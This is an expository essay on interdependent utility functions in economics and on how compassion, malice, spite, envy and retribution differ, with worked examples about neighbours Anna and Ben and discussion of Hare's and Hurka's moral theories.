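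Each of these rankings satisfies the axioms and has its own utility function. (Ethical preferences that obey independence can't favour a fair coin toss, which is why Diamond aimed that example at Harsanyi.) If Anna weighted the two rankings the same way in every choice, a single function with a concern weight somewhere between 0.2 and 1 would describe her choices. If she follows the ethical ranking when she votes and the subjective one when she talks to her builders, a single function needs outcomes that specify which of these she is doing. Either way, a function that fits her choices would leave out her disapproval. If she builds the garage while believing that she shouldn't, it would assign the same numbers to her as to a neighbour who builds one and sees nothing wrong with it.

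## What happens when each person's utility depends on other people's utility?

In the formula U_A = u_A + c·u_B, Anna cares about Ben's welfare, but the formula leaves out how Ben might feel about Anna. Suppose she wants him to get whatever he wants, and part of what he wants is for her to get whatever she wants. Then her utility depends on his, which depends on hers, and so on. Economists call such utilities interdependent.

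In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) gives a reason to accept the regress. If Anna is glad because Ben is happy, then his final utility should matter to her, not just the part that comes from his own outcome. Some economists take this dependence literally, as a fact about moods. In *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, Vásquez and Weretka (2020) model it as emotional contagion, in which one person's happiness raises or lowers another's. If utility only represents preferences, as it has so far, the two people's preferences have to be consistent, but no emotion has to spread between them.

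### Solving the loop

Let u_A and u_B be each person's self-regarding utility, which leaves out any concern for the other. Let a be Anna's weight on Ben's whole utility and b his weight on hers:

U_A = u_A + a·U_B

U_B = u_B + b·U_A

Putting the second equation into the first gives U_A = u_A + a·u_B + ab·U_A, and therefore

U_A = (u_A + a·u_B)/(1 − ab)

Ben's solution is the same with the letters swapped. In the garden example, Anna and Ben have self-regarding utilities of 5 and 8 if Ben keeps the garden. If both weights are 0.5, Anna adds half of Ben's 8 and gets 9, while Ben adds half of Anna's 5 and gets 10.5. Each then redoes the sum with the other's new number, which gives 10.25 and 12.5. The numbers keep rising by smaller and smaller steps towards 12 and 14, which satisfy both equations because 12 is 5 plus half of 14, and 14 is 8 plus half of 12.

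The table gives Anna's utility and then Ben's for each of the three options.

| Both weights | Keep the garden (5, 8) | Build the garage (7, 2) | Clear the land for nothing (4, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 14 | 10.7, 7.3 | 6.7, 5.3 |
| −0.5 | 1.3, 7.3 | 8, −2 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | −7, −6 | −3.7, −5.3 | −2.7, −3.3 |
| −2 | 3.7, 0.7 | −1, 4 | 0, 2 |

In the first two rows, Anna ranks the options just as she did when she cared only about u_B. This is because when ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab changes the size of her numbers but not their order. So with two people, Ben's love or hatred of Anna doesn't affect what she prefers.

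That result does depend on how we scale Ben's utility. Jamison's altruists put a weight of one half on their own payoff and one half on the other player's utility. An altruist facing a selfish opponent therefore weighs the two payoffs equally, while one facing another altruist puts two thirds of the weight on her own payoff and one third on the other's. Jamison concludes that it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish person than with an altruist, because an altruistic victim gets some utility from the defector's gain. But this effect comes from the scale. In Jamison's formula, becoming an altruist halves the number attached to a person's own payoff, so anyone who cares about that person's total utility now cares half as much about that payoff. In the garden equations, Ben's concern for Anna adds to his utility without shrinking u_B, so the effect disappears.

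Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object more generally that two utility functions can represent the same preferences of Ben's, yet give Anna different preferences when put into the same formula for her. They therefore define altruism without numbers. One person is more altruistic than another if Ben would always prefer the first person's choices, whatever his preferences were. Someone is an altruist if she departs from her own ranking only where Ben's conflicts with it. These definitions avoid the problem of scale, but they can't express how much Anna cares.

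### Too much love, too much hate

The last two rows of the table are absurd. When both weights are 2, Anna and Ben care very strongly about each other, yet both most prefer to clear the land for nothing, which is the worst option for Anna and no better for Ben than the garage. The denominator 1 − ab is −3, so U_A = −(u_A + 2·u_B)/3, and anything good for either of them lowers both utilities. When both weights are −2, they hate each other, yet Anna most wants Ben to keep his garden, which is best for him, and Ben most wants Anna to have her garage, which is best for her.

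Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote the economist David Pearce's explanation of the first case. If Anna loses one unit of self-regarding utility, her utility falls by 1, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and the fall never stops. Jamison makes the same point with two people who each have a payoff of 1 and put a weight of 2 on the other's utility. If they keep updating, their utilities go from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit, but the equations' only solution is −1 each. Jamison therefore defines utility as the limit of the updating, not the solution of the equations, so these two people have no utilities. For two people with linear utilities like these, a limit exists whenever both weights lie strictly between −1 and 1.

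For the second case, Ray and Vohra credit the economist Ted Bergstrom with a story about Hatfield and McCoy, who hate each other and each put a weight of −2 on the other's utility. Both enjoy whiskey, and each can drink at most one unit. Solving the equations shows that each man gains two thirds of a unit of utility for each unit the other drinks and loses one third for each unit he drinks himself. So neither drinks and both get 0, though both would get one third if each drank a full unit.

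The equations may also have no solution, or several. If both weights are exactly 1, U_A has to exceed U_B by u_A while U_B exceeds U_A by u_B, which is impossible if u_A and u_B are both positive. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, the equations hold when both utilities are 0 and when both are 1. Ray and Vohra take this example from Vásquez and Weretka and describe it as two people in love who could both be happy or both be unhappy.

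### Bergstrom's condition

With more than two people, we can write the weights as a table, or matrix, C. The entry c_ij is person i's weight on person j's utility, and the diagonal entries are zero. If u lists everyone's self-regarding utility and U everyone's total utility, then U = u + C·U, and so

U = (I − C)^(−1)·u

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, shows that the well-behaved systems can be studied as ones in which I − C has a "dominant diagonal". In the simplest version, this means that the weights each person puts on everyone else, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 1:

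Σ_(j≠i) |c_ij| < 1 for every person i

The full condition lets us choose the units first. It holds if there are positive numbers d_i, one for each person, such that d_i > Σ_(j≠i) d_j·|c_ij| for everyone. For Anna and Ben, this becomes |ab| < 1. Anna can have a weight of 2 on Ben if his weight on her is 0.25, but they can't both have a weight of 2. When the condition holds, the inverse equals the sum I + C + C² + C³ + …. Here C is everyone's direct concern for others, C² is the concern that passes through one other person, C³ is the concern that passes through two, and so on. The sum converges because, in the chosen units, each round of concern is weaker than the one before.

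In a large population, even slight benevolence towards everyone breaks the condition. Suppose ten villagers each have a self-regarding utility of 1 and put a weight of 0.1 on each of the others. Each person's weights add up to 0.9, and everyone's utility is 10. If an eleventh villager joins with the same self-regarding utility and the same mutual weights, each person's weights add up to 1 and there is no solution. With twelve villagers, the weights add up to 1.1 and everyone's utility is −10. If all eight billion people gave each other the same positive weight, it would have to be less than about one in eight billion.

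A small weight on other people's total utility can amount to a lot of concern, because their total utility includes their own concern for others. If we solve the equations for the ten villagers, each values another villager's self-regarding utility half as much as their own, although the original weight was only a tenth. As everyone's weights approach a total of 1, the villagers come closer to valuing one another as much as themselves.

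### The enemy of an enemy

Concern that passes through other people can also change sign. Suppose that Anna has a weight of −0.5 on Ben, Ben has a weight of −0.5 on a third neighbour, Carla, and nobody has any other feelings about anyone. Then:

U_C = u_C

U_B = u_B − 0.5·u_C

U_A = u_A − 0.5·U_B = u_A − 0.5·u_B + 0.25·u_C

Anna has no direct concern for Carla, but her derived weight on Carla's welfare is +0.25, because Carla's good fortune annoys Ben and Anna likes Ben to be annoyed. If Carla hates Ben as much as he hates her, Anna's derived weight on Carla rises to +0.33, and her derived weight on Ben goes from −0.5 to −0.67.

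In general, we multiply the weights along the chain, so the result is positive if the number of negative links is even and negative if it is odd. If Anna loves Ben with a weight of +0.5 and Ben hates Carla with a weight of −0.5, Anna's derived weight on Carla is −0.25. She would give something up to make Carla worse off, purely out of affection for Ben.

A derived weight of +0.25 is not benevolence in the sense used so far, because Anna doesn't want Carla to do well for Carla's sake. If Ben made peace with Carla, Anna would stop caring about her. But while Ben's feelings stayed the same, an observer who saw only Anna's choices couldn't distinguish her from someone mildly fond of Carla. So we can judge whether concern is benevolent or malevolent only from the sign of the direct weight, the one in the equations before we solve them.

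### Efficient hatred

Ray and Vohra ask how people with such utilities would behave if each person's utility depended only on their own action and on other people's utilities. They assume that the system is "coherent", which rules out explosions and multiple solutions, and that it stays coherent when we hold some people's utilities fixed. They also assume that each person's utility varies continuously with everyone else's. They prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.)

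In the linear case with two weights of −0.5, Anna and Ben hate each other but still reach an outcome that can't be improved for both. Anna's action affects only u_A directly, and her total utility rises with u_A, so she makes u_A as large as she can. Ben does the same with u_B. Any other outcome lowers u_A by some amount s and u_B by some amount t. Anna is better off only if t is more than twice s, and Ben only if s is more than twice t, which can't both be true. This argument doesn't apply to Hatfield and McCoy because their weights of −2 violate coherence.

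For smooth utilities in general, Ray and Vohra offer the intuition that when a person has already chosen the best action for herself, a small change in it barely affects her utility. Since her action affects others only through her utility, the change barely affects them either. Ray and Vohra call this argument incomplete and instead prove the result by induction on the number of players.

If people all love each other, so that all the weights are positive, a single outcome is best for everybody, and every equilibrium reaches it. If they hate each other, the Pareto optimal outcomes generally involve conflicts in which one person can do better only at another's expense.

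The theorem is less reassuring about malice than it may sound, because it assumes that people can't attack one another. In its setting, Anna can annoy Ben only by enjoying her own life. The theorem doesn't cover the garden example, where Anna's garage takes Ben's land regardless of how either of them feels. It also doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. Ray and Vohra show that we can write the prisoner's dilemma as a game of this kind only by giving up coherence or continuity.

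Pareto optimality is also a weak standard where there is malice. In one of Jamison's prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each −6. If one player is selfish and the other enjoys doing better than an opponent, mutual defection gives the second player a utility of 2, because the first player is so unhappy. No other outcome would make the selfish player better off without making the other worse off, so mutual defection is now Pareto optimal.

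### When each wants only what the other wants

Simon, Saari and Keller want to use interdependent utilities to advise people who make decisions together. They call concern for another person's overall value general altruism, and concern for that person's own outcomes specific altruism, and they work out when the first reduces to the second. In their basic model, each person's overall value is a weighted average of their own enjoyment and the other person's overall value. The system is coherent if the weights are positive and sum to one. For more complicated utilities involving two people, they show that a local solution exists as long as the product of the two people's marginal responses to each other isn't 1.

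They apply this to a couple choosing a restaurant. The first diner likes spicy food but puts a weight of 0.2 on his own enjoyment and 0.8 on his partner's overall value. The second likes mild food and puts 0.5 on her own enjoyment and 0.5 on his overall value. Solving the equations gives the first diner a weight of one third on his own enjoyment and two thirds on hers, and the second a weight of five sixths on her own and one sixth on his. On a scale of spiciness from 0 to 1, the couple should choose somewhere between about 0.01 and 0.06. The diners never want exactly the same thing unless they had the same tastes to begin with.

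Now suppose that neither of them puts any weight on their own enjoyment. The equations become "his value equals hers" and "her value equals his", which hold whenever the two values are equal, whatever the number. Each wants to go wherever the other does, and nothing about the restaurants gives either of them a reason to prefer one. If both somehow wanted Thai food, each could correctly say that they wanted it because the other did, and the same would be true of any other food. So pure altruists can share a preference without contradiction, but altruism alone can't give them one.

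Dziewulski and Woźny describe such a person as a conformist, who always adopts the other's preferences. They define a person's "core" preferences as those the person has when the other is indifferent, so a conformist's core preference is indifference between everything. The same is true of a "contrarian", who always wants the opposite of what the other wants. Pure malice, like pure altruism, therefore includes no core preference for one option over another. Two contrarians can hold any pair of opposite rankings, but a conformist and a contrarian paired together must both be indifferent between everything.

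A small weight on one's own enjoyment removes the problem, but what two near-perfect altruists want then depends heavily on how their weights compare. If the first diner puts a weight of 0.01 on his own enjoyment and the second puts none on hers, both end up caring only about his. If both put 0.01 on their own, each ends up giving the two diners' enjoyment almost equal weight. If he puts 0.02 and she puts 0.01, his enjoyment gets about two thirds of the weight in his own utility and in hers.

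### Caring only about the other's self-regarding utility

The usual way to avoid this loop is to assume that people care only about each other's self-regarding utility, which takes us back to U_A = u_A + c·u_B. Ray and Vohra trace one version to the economist Paul Samuelson, who gave each person a "first-level" utility from their own consumption and a second-level utility that depended on everyone's first-level utilities. Without the loop, the weights no longer need to be restricted. Anna and Ben can each care twice as much about the other as about themselves, and each will insist that the other take the bigger slice of cake. Even the diners with no self-interest have definite preferences, since he wants mild food for her and she wants spicy food for him.

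Simon, Saari and Keller report that David Bell and Ralph Keeney defended this restriction partly because concern for overall value involves counting the same benefits twice. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations all at once avoids the endless process of adjustment. That deals with the regress. It is less clear that it deals with the double counting, since Ben's pleasure at Anna's good fortune still adds to her utility after we have solved the equations. (Whether it should also count again when we add utilities across a whole society is a question for a later section.)

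The escape leaves out what other people gain from their own altruism, an objection that Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) make to the traditional model in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*. Suppose that Ben could give up his garden to spend more time looking after his grandchildren. His self-regarding utility, u_B, would fall from 8 to 3, and theirs would rise from 0 to 10. He values theirs as much as his own, so his total utility would rise from 8 to 13. If Anna cares about his total utility, she'll be glad that he gives up the garden. If she cares only about u_B, she'll want him to keep it, even though he'd rather give it up.

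The omission has a larger effect on the weights of more distant descendants. Suppose that each generation puts a weight of 1/3 on its children, 1/9 on its grandchildren, 1/27 on its great-grandchildren and so on. If these weights apply to total utility rather than only to self-regarding utility, each generation also cares about its descendants through the concern of the generations in between. The resulting weights on self-regarding utility are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, so the great-grandchildren count four times as much. The weights also fall by two thirds at the first step but by only one third at each later step, a pattern economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (2017) derives this pattern from axioms for concern about descendants' total utility, and proves that it is the only case in which the weight on one generation's consumption doesn't depend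 on how much other generations consume.

Samuelson saw that one could go on to third-level utilities and beyond, but he didn't pursue it because, if the process converges, everyone's utility is a function of the first-level utilities anyway. He was right about what people want at a given moment, since we could put the derived weights into the simpler formula and get the same rankings. But those weights would be wrong as soon as someone's feelings changed. If Anna cared about Ben's total utility and he fell out with his grandchildren, she would stop wanting him to give up the garden for them, but a formula with fixed weights on everyone's self-regarding utility would imply that she still wanted it.

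Restricting Anna's concern to u_B also has an advantage, because it excludes Ben's hatreds along with his attachments. His grudge against Carla then gives Anna no reason to want Carla to suffer. If Anna cared about everything Ben wants, she would share his ill will towards Carla as well as his concern for his grandchildren.

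## How does not wanting others to suffer differ from wanting them to suffer?

In the formula U_A = u_A + c·u_B, compassion and malice differ only in the sign of the concern weight c, with indifference at zero. The axioms of expected utility are compatible with either sign. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms, the reversed ranking does too, and its utility function is the negative of the original. So if rationality only means obeying the axioms, wanting Ben to suffer is as rational as wanting him not to.

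Indifference lies between compassion and malice, but ordinary English can describe it in the same words as compassion. "Anna doesn't want Ben to suffer" is true if she would be sorry to see him suffer, but also if she doesn't care either way. Compassion here means a preference that he not suffer, which an indifferent person lacks.

Most people would say that compassion and malice differ by more than a plus or minus sign in a utility function. They may differ in at least five ways: what they are about, whether everyone who has them can get what they want, whether they have a natural limit, whether someone who has them would still endorse them after trading places with the other person, and whether they are good or bad in themselves.

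### Both attitudes follow the other person's wants

Malice can depend on what the other person wants as closely as compassion does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which concerns AI systems but also draws on research about humans, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. On this definition, Anna can't act on her spite towards Ben without some idea of what he wants, and to be an effective enemy she has to know him as well as a good friend does. If Ben tires of gardening, his friend loses a reason to help him keep his garden, and Anna loses a reason to ruin it.

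The main contrast is between these two attitudes and a preference for a fixed outcome. A commuter might want a road through Ben's garden because it would save her ten minutes a day. She may harm him as much as an enemy would, but she would want the road just as much if he were happy to sell.

The two attitudes still differ in how much Anna can learn from Ben. If she is benevolent and has no stake of her own, he can get what he wants by telling her what it is. If she is malevolent, he does better to hide it or lie, and since she should expect that, she can learn little from what he says. (In the folk tale, Br'er Rabbit begs his captor not to throw him into the briar patch, which is where he wants to go.) Even a benevolent Anna can't trust everything Ben says if helping him requires Anna to give something up, because he then has a reason to exaggerate how badly off he is. But he has no reason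 to mislead her about which outcome he prefers.

### Compassion can satisfy everyone at once

Let s_A and s_B be the amounts that Anna and Ben suffer, starting from zero, and treat each person's welfare as minus that person's suffering. The usual formula, with the same concern weight for both, then becomes

U_A = −s_A − c·s_B

U_B = −s_B − c·s_A

The table gives Anna's utility and then Ben's, for concern weights of 1 and −1.

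| Anna's suffering, Ben's suffering | Both compassionate (c = 1) | Both malicious (c = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10, 0 | −10, −10 | −10, 10 |
| 10, 10 | −20, −20 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 10 | −10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| 0, 20 | −20, −20 | 20, −20 |

The compassionate pair have the same utility in every row, so they never disagree, and both are best off when nobody suffers. The same would be true of a thousand people who all cared about one another. The malicious pair have exactly opposite utilities, so whatever one gains, the other loses. They are as content with 10 units of suffering each as with none.

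Weaker malice leaves more room for agreement. With c = −0.5, two enemies each have a utility of 0 if neither suffers and −5 if both suffer by 10, so they have a reason to call a truce. Each would still like it best if only the other suffered.

Two people who want each other to suffer can both get that wish. If Anna and Ben both suffer, each has what they want for the other, but neither has what they want for themselves. The conflict is therefore between Anna's malice and Ben's wish not to suffer, and it arises even if only Anna is malicious. Compassion for Ben agrees with his wish not to suffer, while malice opposes it. Ben almost certainly has that wish already, since a large part of what makes an experience suffering is that the person having it wants it to stop.

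The conflict becomes logically unavoidable if each wants to thwart everything the other wants, including the other's malicious wishes. Anna then gets what she wants exactly when Ben doesn't, so one of them can succeed but not both. If each instead wants all of the other's wishes to be fulfilled, they succeed or fail together.

Compassionate people can also disagree. Two people in pain may each want the other to have the only dose of painkiller. A second dose would end their disagreement, but two people who want each other to be in pain would still be in conflict however many doses there were.

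### Compassion has a stopping point, but so can malice

When Ben's suffering rises from 10 to 20, the malicious Anna's utility doubles. Her preference can never be fully satisfied unless there is a limit to how much he can suffer, whereas the compassionate Anna's is fully satisfied once he stops suffering. If Anna must give up 0.2 units of her own welfare to change Ben's suffering by one unit, the compassionate Anna will do so until his suffering reaches zero. The malicious Anna will keep doing so as long as she values another unit of his suffering more than the welfare she gives up.

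Compassion has a best outcome but no worst one, while malice has a worst outcome (Ben at peace) but no best one. This asymmetry arises because suffering has a floor at zero and no obvious ceiling, not because of the sign of the concern weight. With happiness, the limits are reversed. Someone who wants other people to be as happy as possible may never be fully satisfied, while someone who begrudges them any happiness would be satisfied once they had none. So the aim of ending suffering can be fully achieved, but this isn't true of benevolence in general.

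Malice needn't be insatiable either. Many people who knock down someone who insulted them don't want to keep hurting them. We can represent such a person with a utility function that counts Ben's suffering only up to 10 units, which breaks no axiom.

Ben doesn't suffer if he is dead or permanently unconscious, so if Anna wants only that Ben not suffer, she has no reason, for his sake, to prefer him alive and happy. Most compassionate people want more for others than the absence of suffering. If Anna is malicious and wants Ben to suffer, she needs him to stay alive and conscious.

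### Changing places with the victim

The British moral philosopher Richard Hare proposed a way of arguing with people who want to harm others. He held that moral judgements are prescriptive, meaning that they tell someone what to do, and universal, meaning that they apply no matter who is in each position (Baron, 2023, *Richard M. Hare*). If Anna says that she ought to torment Ben, she must also accept that someone ought to torment her if she were in exactly his situation. She has to imagine having his character and desires as well as his circumstances.

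In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) reconstructs Hare's argument with an example. A professor would like to cycle to the office on a fine day, with a preference of strength 4. Two students waiting for him would prefer that he drive, with strengths of 3 and 2.

1. The professor imagines being each student in turn, with that student's desires.
2. Hare assumes a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. If you fully know what you would prefer in a hypothetical case, you now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength.
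3. The professor therefore has a preference of 4 for cycling and preferences of 3 and 2 against it, all of them his own.
4. He weighs them as he would any conflicting desires. The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive.

Now suppose that Anna wants Ben to be in pain with a strength of 3, and that he wants to avoid the pain with a strength of 8. When she imagines being Ben, she acquires an aversion of 8 to being hurt in his position, which outweighs her malice. If she wants to relieve his pain instead, the preference she acquires points the same way as the one she started with. Compassion therefore passes this test easily, unless helping Ben is costly for her or for someone else. (Other kinds of benevolence can fail it. If Anna wants to make Ben dig for the good of his health, she may find that in his place she would hate it.)

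Baron suggests that few Nazis would have gone on prescribing the Holocaust for a case in which they were the victims. That seems likely, but it is a conjecture about what people would accept, and the logic of "ought" doesn't guarantee it. A malicious person can also avoid Hare's argument by making no moral claim. Anna can want Ben to suffer without thinking that anybody *ought* to make him suffer.

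The argument also has a gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The professor's three preferences are about three different situations: the real one, and two imaginary ones in which he is a student. Cycling to work today satisfies the first preference without frustrating the other two. With one student, we can fix this by requiring a single prescription for both situations and letting the stronger preference decide it. With two students this fails, because the professor's preference of 4 is compared separately with the 3 in one imaginary situation and the 2 in the other, and is stronger than each. By the same reasoning, a tormentor whose malice has a strength of 4 could overrule two victims whose aversions add up to 5.

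The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested that the professor pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely, much as in Harsanyi's impartial standpoint. The preferences then add up as Hare intended. But Hare wanted to avoid make-believe, and Rabinowicz objects that if we only pretend to accept the premises, we won't really accept the conclusion.

### Hare's fanatic

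Hare knew that some people might accept the result of changing places. His "fanatic" believes that heretics should burn, including himself if he turned out to be one. Baron distinguishes this from a reasonable willingness to risk being harmed. Someone can support compulsory vaccination knowing that it will seriously harm a few people, perhaps including her, because she would accept that small risk for the protection. The fanatic wants heretics to burn even if it benefits nobody, and however much he would object if he were one.

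Hare answered that the fanatic hasn't imagined the heretic's position vividly enough. Baron doesn't think this settles the matter, because the fanatic can imagine the flames perfectly well and still disregard what he would want if he were the heretic. Some committed racists may be like this. Hare thought the theory could deal with such people, but added that the argument works in any case on "ordinary non-fanatical people".

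A problem with Conditional Reflection makes the fanatic harder to answer. In Rabinowicz's example, someone imagines being a sadist. She knows she would then want to hurt people, but she doesn't now want her imaginary sadistic self to hurt anyone, because she regards that preference as corrupt. So the principle seems to need an exception for corrupt preferences. This exception would favour compassion, since a victim who imagines being the sadist needn't take on any of the sadist's malice. But the fanatic can use the same exception. He thinks heresy has corrupted the heretic's mind, so he can decline to take on the heretic's wish not to burn. We can't say that the sadist's preference is corrupt and the heretic's isn't without already having a view about which preferences are bad.

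### Hurka's account of loving evil

The philosopher Thomas Hurka offers such a view in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010). He starts from some things that are good or evil independently of anyone's attitude to them, such as pleasure and pain, and treats virtue and vice as fitting or unfitting attitudes to these things. He counts wanting something, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it as ways of "loving" it, and wanting it gone and being pained by it as ways of "hating" it. The person must have these attitudes to the thing for itself, not for what it leads to.

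| | Loving it | Hating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's pleasure (good) | benevolence: good | envy: evil |
| Ben's pain (evil) | malice: evil | compassion: good |

Hurka's rule works like multiplying signs. Loving and good are plus, while hating and evil are minus, so hating an evil is good. His account is called recursive because the rule also applies to its own results. *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller, 2012) discusses an example in which A is happy, B is envious and pained by A's happiness, and C enjoys B's envious pain. A's pleasure is good, so B's pain at it is evil, and therefore C's pleasure in B's pain is also evil.

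Compassion and malice are mirror images in the multiplication itself. The premise that pain is evil makes compassion a virtue and malice a vice, and if pain were good, this would be reversed.

Hurka's account also implies that a concern weight of zero isn't morally neutral. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2009) distinguishes "pure" vices such as malice from vices of indifference such as callousness. Hurka thinks our attitudes should ideally be proportional to the good or evil they are about, so that a pain five times as bad troubles us five times as much, whoever feels it. Small departures from this ideal don't count as vices. Hurka considers someone reasonably virtuous if she cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's, which is a concern weight of about 0.77. She would choose 9 units of good for herself over 10 for someone else, but would give up 7 so that the other person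 could have 10. Someone with a weight of 0.01 would be viciously selfish. The line between vice and acceptable concern therefore falls somewhere above zero, but the formula doesn't determine where.

Malicious pleasure is a difficult case. Hurka considers it good as pleasure and evil as malice, and in most cases evil on balance. The exception is intense pleasure in someone's mild distress, as when we laugh at a slightly cruel joke. Many people would say instead that pleasure in another's pain isn't good at all. Hurka argued that this leads in a circle. To know whether a pleasure is good, we would first have to know whether its object is evil, and if the object is someone's envious pain, that depends in turn on whether some other pleasure is good. Hiller replies that the circle disappears if the starting rule covers only pleasures that aren't about anyone's pleasure or pain, such as the taste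 of chocolate. We can then judge every other pleasure by what it is about. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, so the logic of the account doesn't force anyone to credit the sadist's enjoyment with some value. (Whether a social total should count it is a question for a later section.)

Hurka also holds that compassionate pain is both good and bad. It is good as a response to evil, but it is still pain, and we sometimes hide our injuries from friends to spare them from it. Hiller suggests that it may be only bad, and that we think it is good because it tends to accompany good things, such as wishing people well and helping them.

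Whether someone wants others to suffer doesn't determine whether their action is right. Hurka borrows Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who pursues a guilty defendant out of personal malice. The prosecution may be right because it prevents further crimes, even though the motive is vicious.

### Envy, rivalry and deterrence

People often want others to do badly without wanting them to suffer for its own sake. One way to tell is to ask what would make the wish go away. If Anna envies Ben because she minds having less than he does, she would be just as happy to close the gap by getting more herself. (Hurka's envious person, who hates Ben's pleasure for itself, is closer to malice.) A rival wants Ben to lose the race because only one of them can win it, and wouldn't mind if he won a different one. Some rivals are also mistaken about the conflict, and the Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence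 that negotiators frequently overestimate how far their interests conflict. Correcting that belief would end a mistaken rival's hostility, but it wouldn't change someone who wanted the other side to do badly anyway.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) separates deterrence from the other motives. A judge has to sentence a rapist who is now too ill to attack anyone again. The judge can secretly send him to a tropical island, on condition that he regularly poses for videos in prison clothes so that the public believes he is serving hard time. As long as the secret is kept, the videos deter others as well as a real sentence would. A judge who cares only about preventing crime therefore has no reason to want him in prison, but many people still feel there is some reason to punish him more harshly.

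The Center on Long-Term Risk counts that feeling as a kind of spite if it involves valuing harm to a wrongdoer for its own sake. It distinguishes three types:

- Generalized spite is a wish to frustrate other agents in general. A preference for imposing large costs on others unconditionally is rare in humans.
- Vengefulness is a wish to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. A preference for punishing some kinds of perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous.
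- Group-specific spite is a wish to harm members of a particular group. Wanting to do great harm to outsiders is more widespread than generalized spite, and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

(The next section covers experiments on how often people pay to harm one another.)

Vengefulness may have evolved because it deters attackers, but vengeful people don't necessarily want deterrence. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and colleagues of evidence that deterrence often isn't their goal. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it prevents future harm. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. People do cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but Jackson and colleagues consider this partly a rationalization.

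If most human malice depends on who the other person is or what they have done, the same person can easily feel compassion for some people and malice towards others. One speculative hypothesis in neuroscience is that both feelings come from a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Under this hypothesis, thinking about someone's suffering is unpleasant if the brain classes them as a friend and pleasant if it classes them as an enemy. Anna's psychology would then be much like the formula, with a concern weight that can change sign, but the two feelings would still affect her attention differently. She could escape the discomfort of sympathy by helping Ben, looking away or deciding that he was an enemy after all, whereas pleasure at his suffering would give her no reason to look away.

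### Is retribution malevolent?

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment, and that punishing them this way is good even if nothing else comes of it. They also hold that it is wrong to punish the innocent, or to punish the guilty more than they deserve. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called retributivism "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy", in which two evils, wickedness and suffering, combine to make a good. Other critics have called it barbaric.

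Suppose Ben has committed a crime for which he deserves 5 units of suffering. The simplest retributive preference would rank outcomes by how close his suffering is to that amount.

| Ben's suffering | Compassion | Malice | Retribution (he deserves 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 | −5 |
| 20 | −20 | 20 | −15 |

Between 0 and 5 units, the retributivist agrees with the malicious person that more suffering is better. Above 5, she agrees with the compassionate person. If Ben turns out to be innocent, he deserves 0 and her preference becomes identical to compassion. (The symmetry around 5 is too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection to punishing too little as much weaker than the objection to punishing too much.)

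It is harder to say whether she wants him to suffer *for its own sake*. Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, argues that retributivists needn't value suffering in itself. Some believe only that there is a duty to punish. Others value the whole made up of the wrong and the response to it, much as the value of a piece of music depends on the order of its notes as well as the notes themselves. These retributivists would prefer that no crime had happened, but once one has, they want the criminal to bear a burden that a purely compassionate person would spare him.

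A similar idea fits Hurka's account. *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) describes a vicious person's pain as an evil, but the combination of their vice and pain as a further "desert-good". *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* attributes to Hurka the view that desert is a third level of value, which depends on how someone's character relates to their pleasure or pain. Someone who wanted the combination would then be loving a good, while someone who wanted only the pain would still be loving an evil.

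The philosopher Victor Tadros objects that valuing the combination has a strange result, because if a person is already suffering, committing a crime would make that suffering valuable. A retributivist can avoid this by saying that suffering has value only when someone imposes it as punishment for the wrong. This condition also helps distinguish retribution from malice. If Ben escapes justice and then develops a painful illness, an enemy may be delighted, but such a retributivist has not got what she wanted.

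According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick distinguished revenge from retribution partly by emotion and personal involvement: revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution may involve no emotion, or only pleasure that justice has been done. In practice, revenge and retribution are often mixed. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy defends what he calls retributive hatred, in which a victim wants an unrepentant and flourishing wrongdoer to be hurt, partly to restore a moral balance. Murphy thinks resentment defends the victim's self-respect.

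Holroyd (2010), in *The Retributive Emotions*, agrees that self-respect calls for some response, but denies that the response has to include a desire for the offender to suffer. The victim might want the offender to admit the wrong or the community to reaffirm her rights. Jean Hampton, who debated the subject with Murphy, argued that punishment should defeat the wrongdoer's claim to be superior, which community service can do as well as pain can. Holroyd therefore proposes that imposing suffering for some purpose is permissible only if no feasible alternative achieves that purpose with less suffering. Holroyd thinks that some retributive desires, narrowly understood, can meet this condition.

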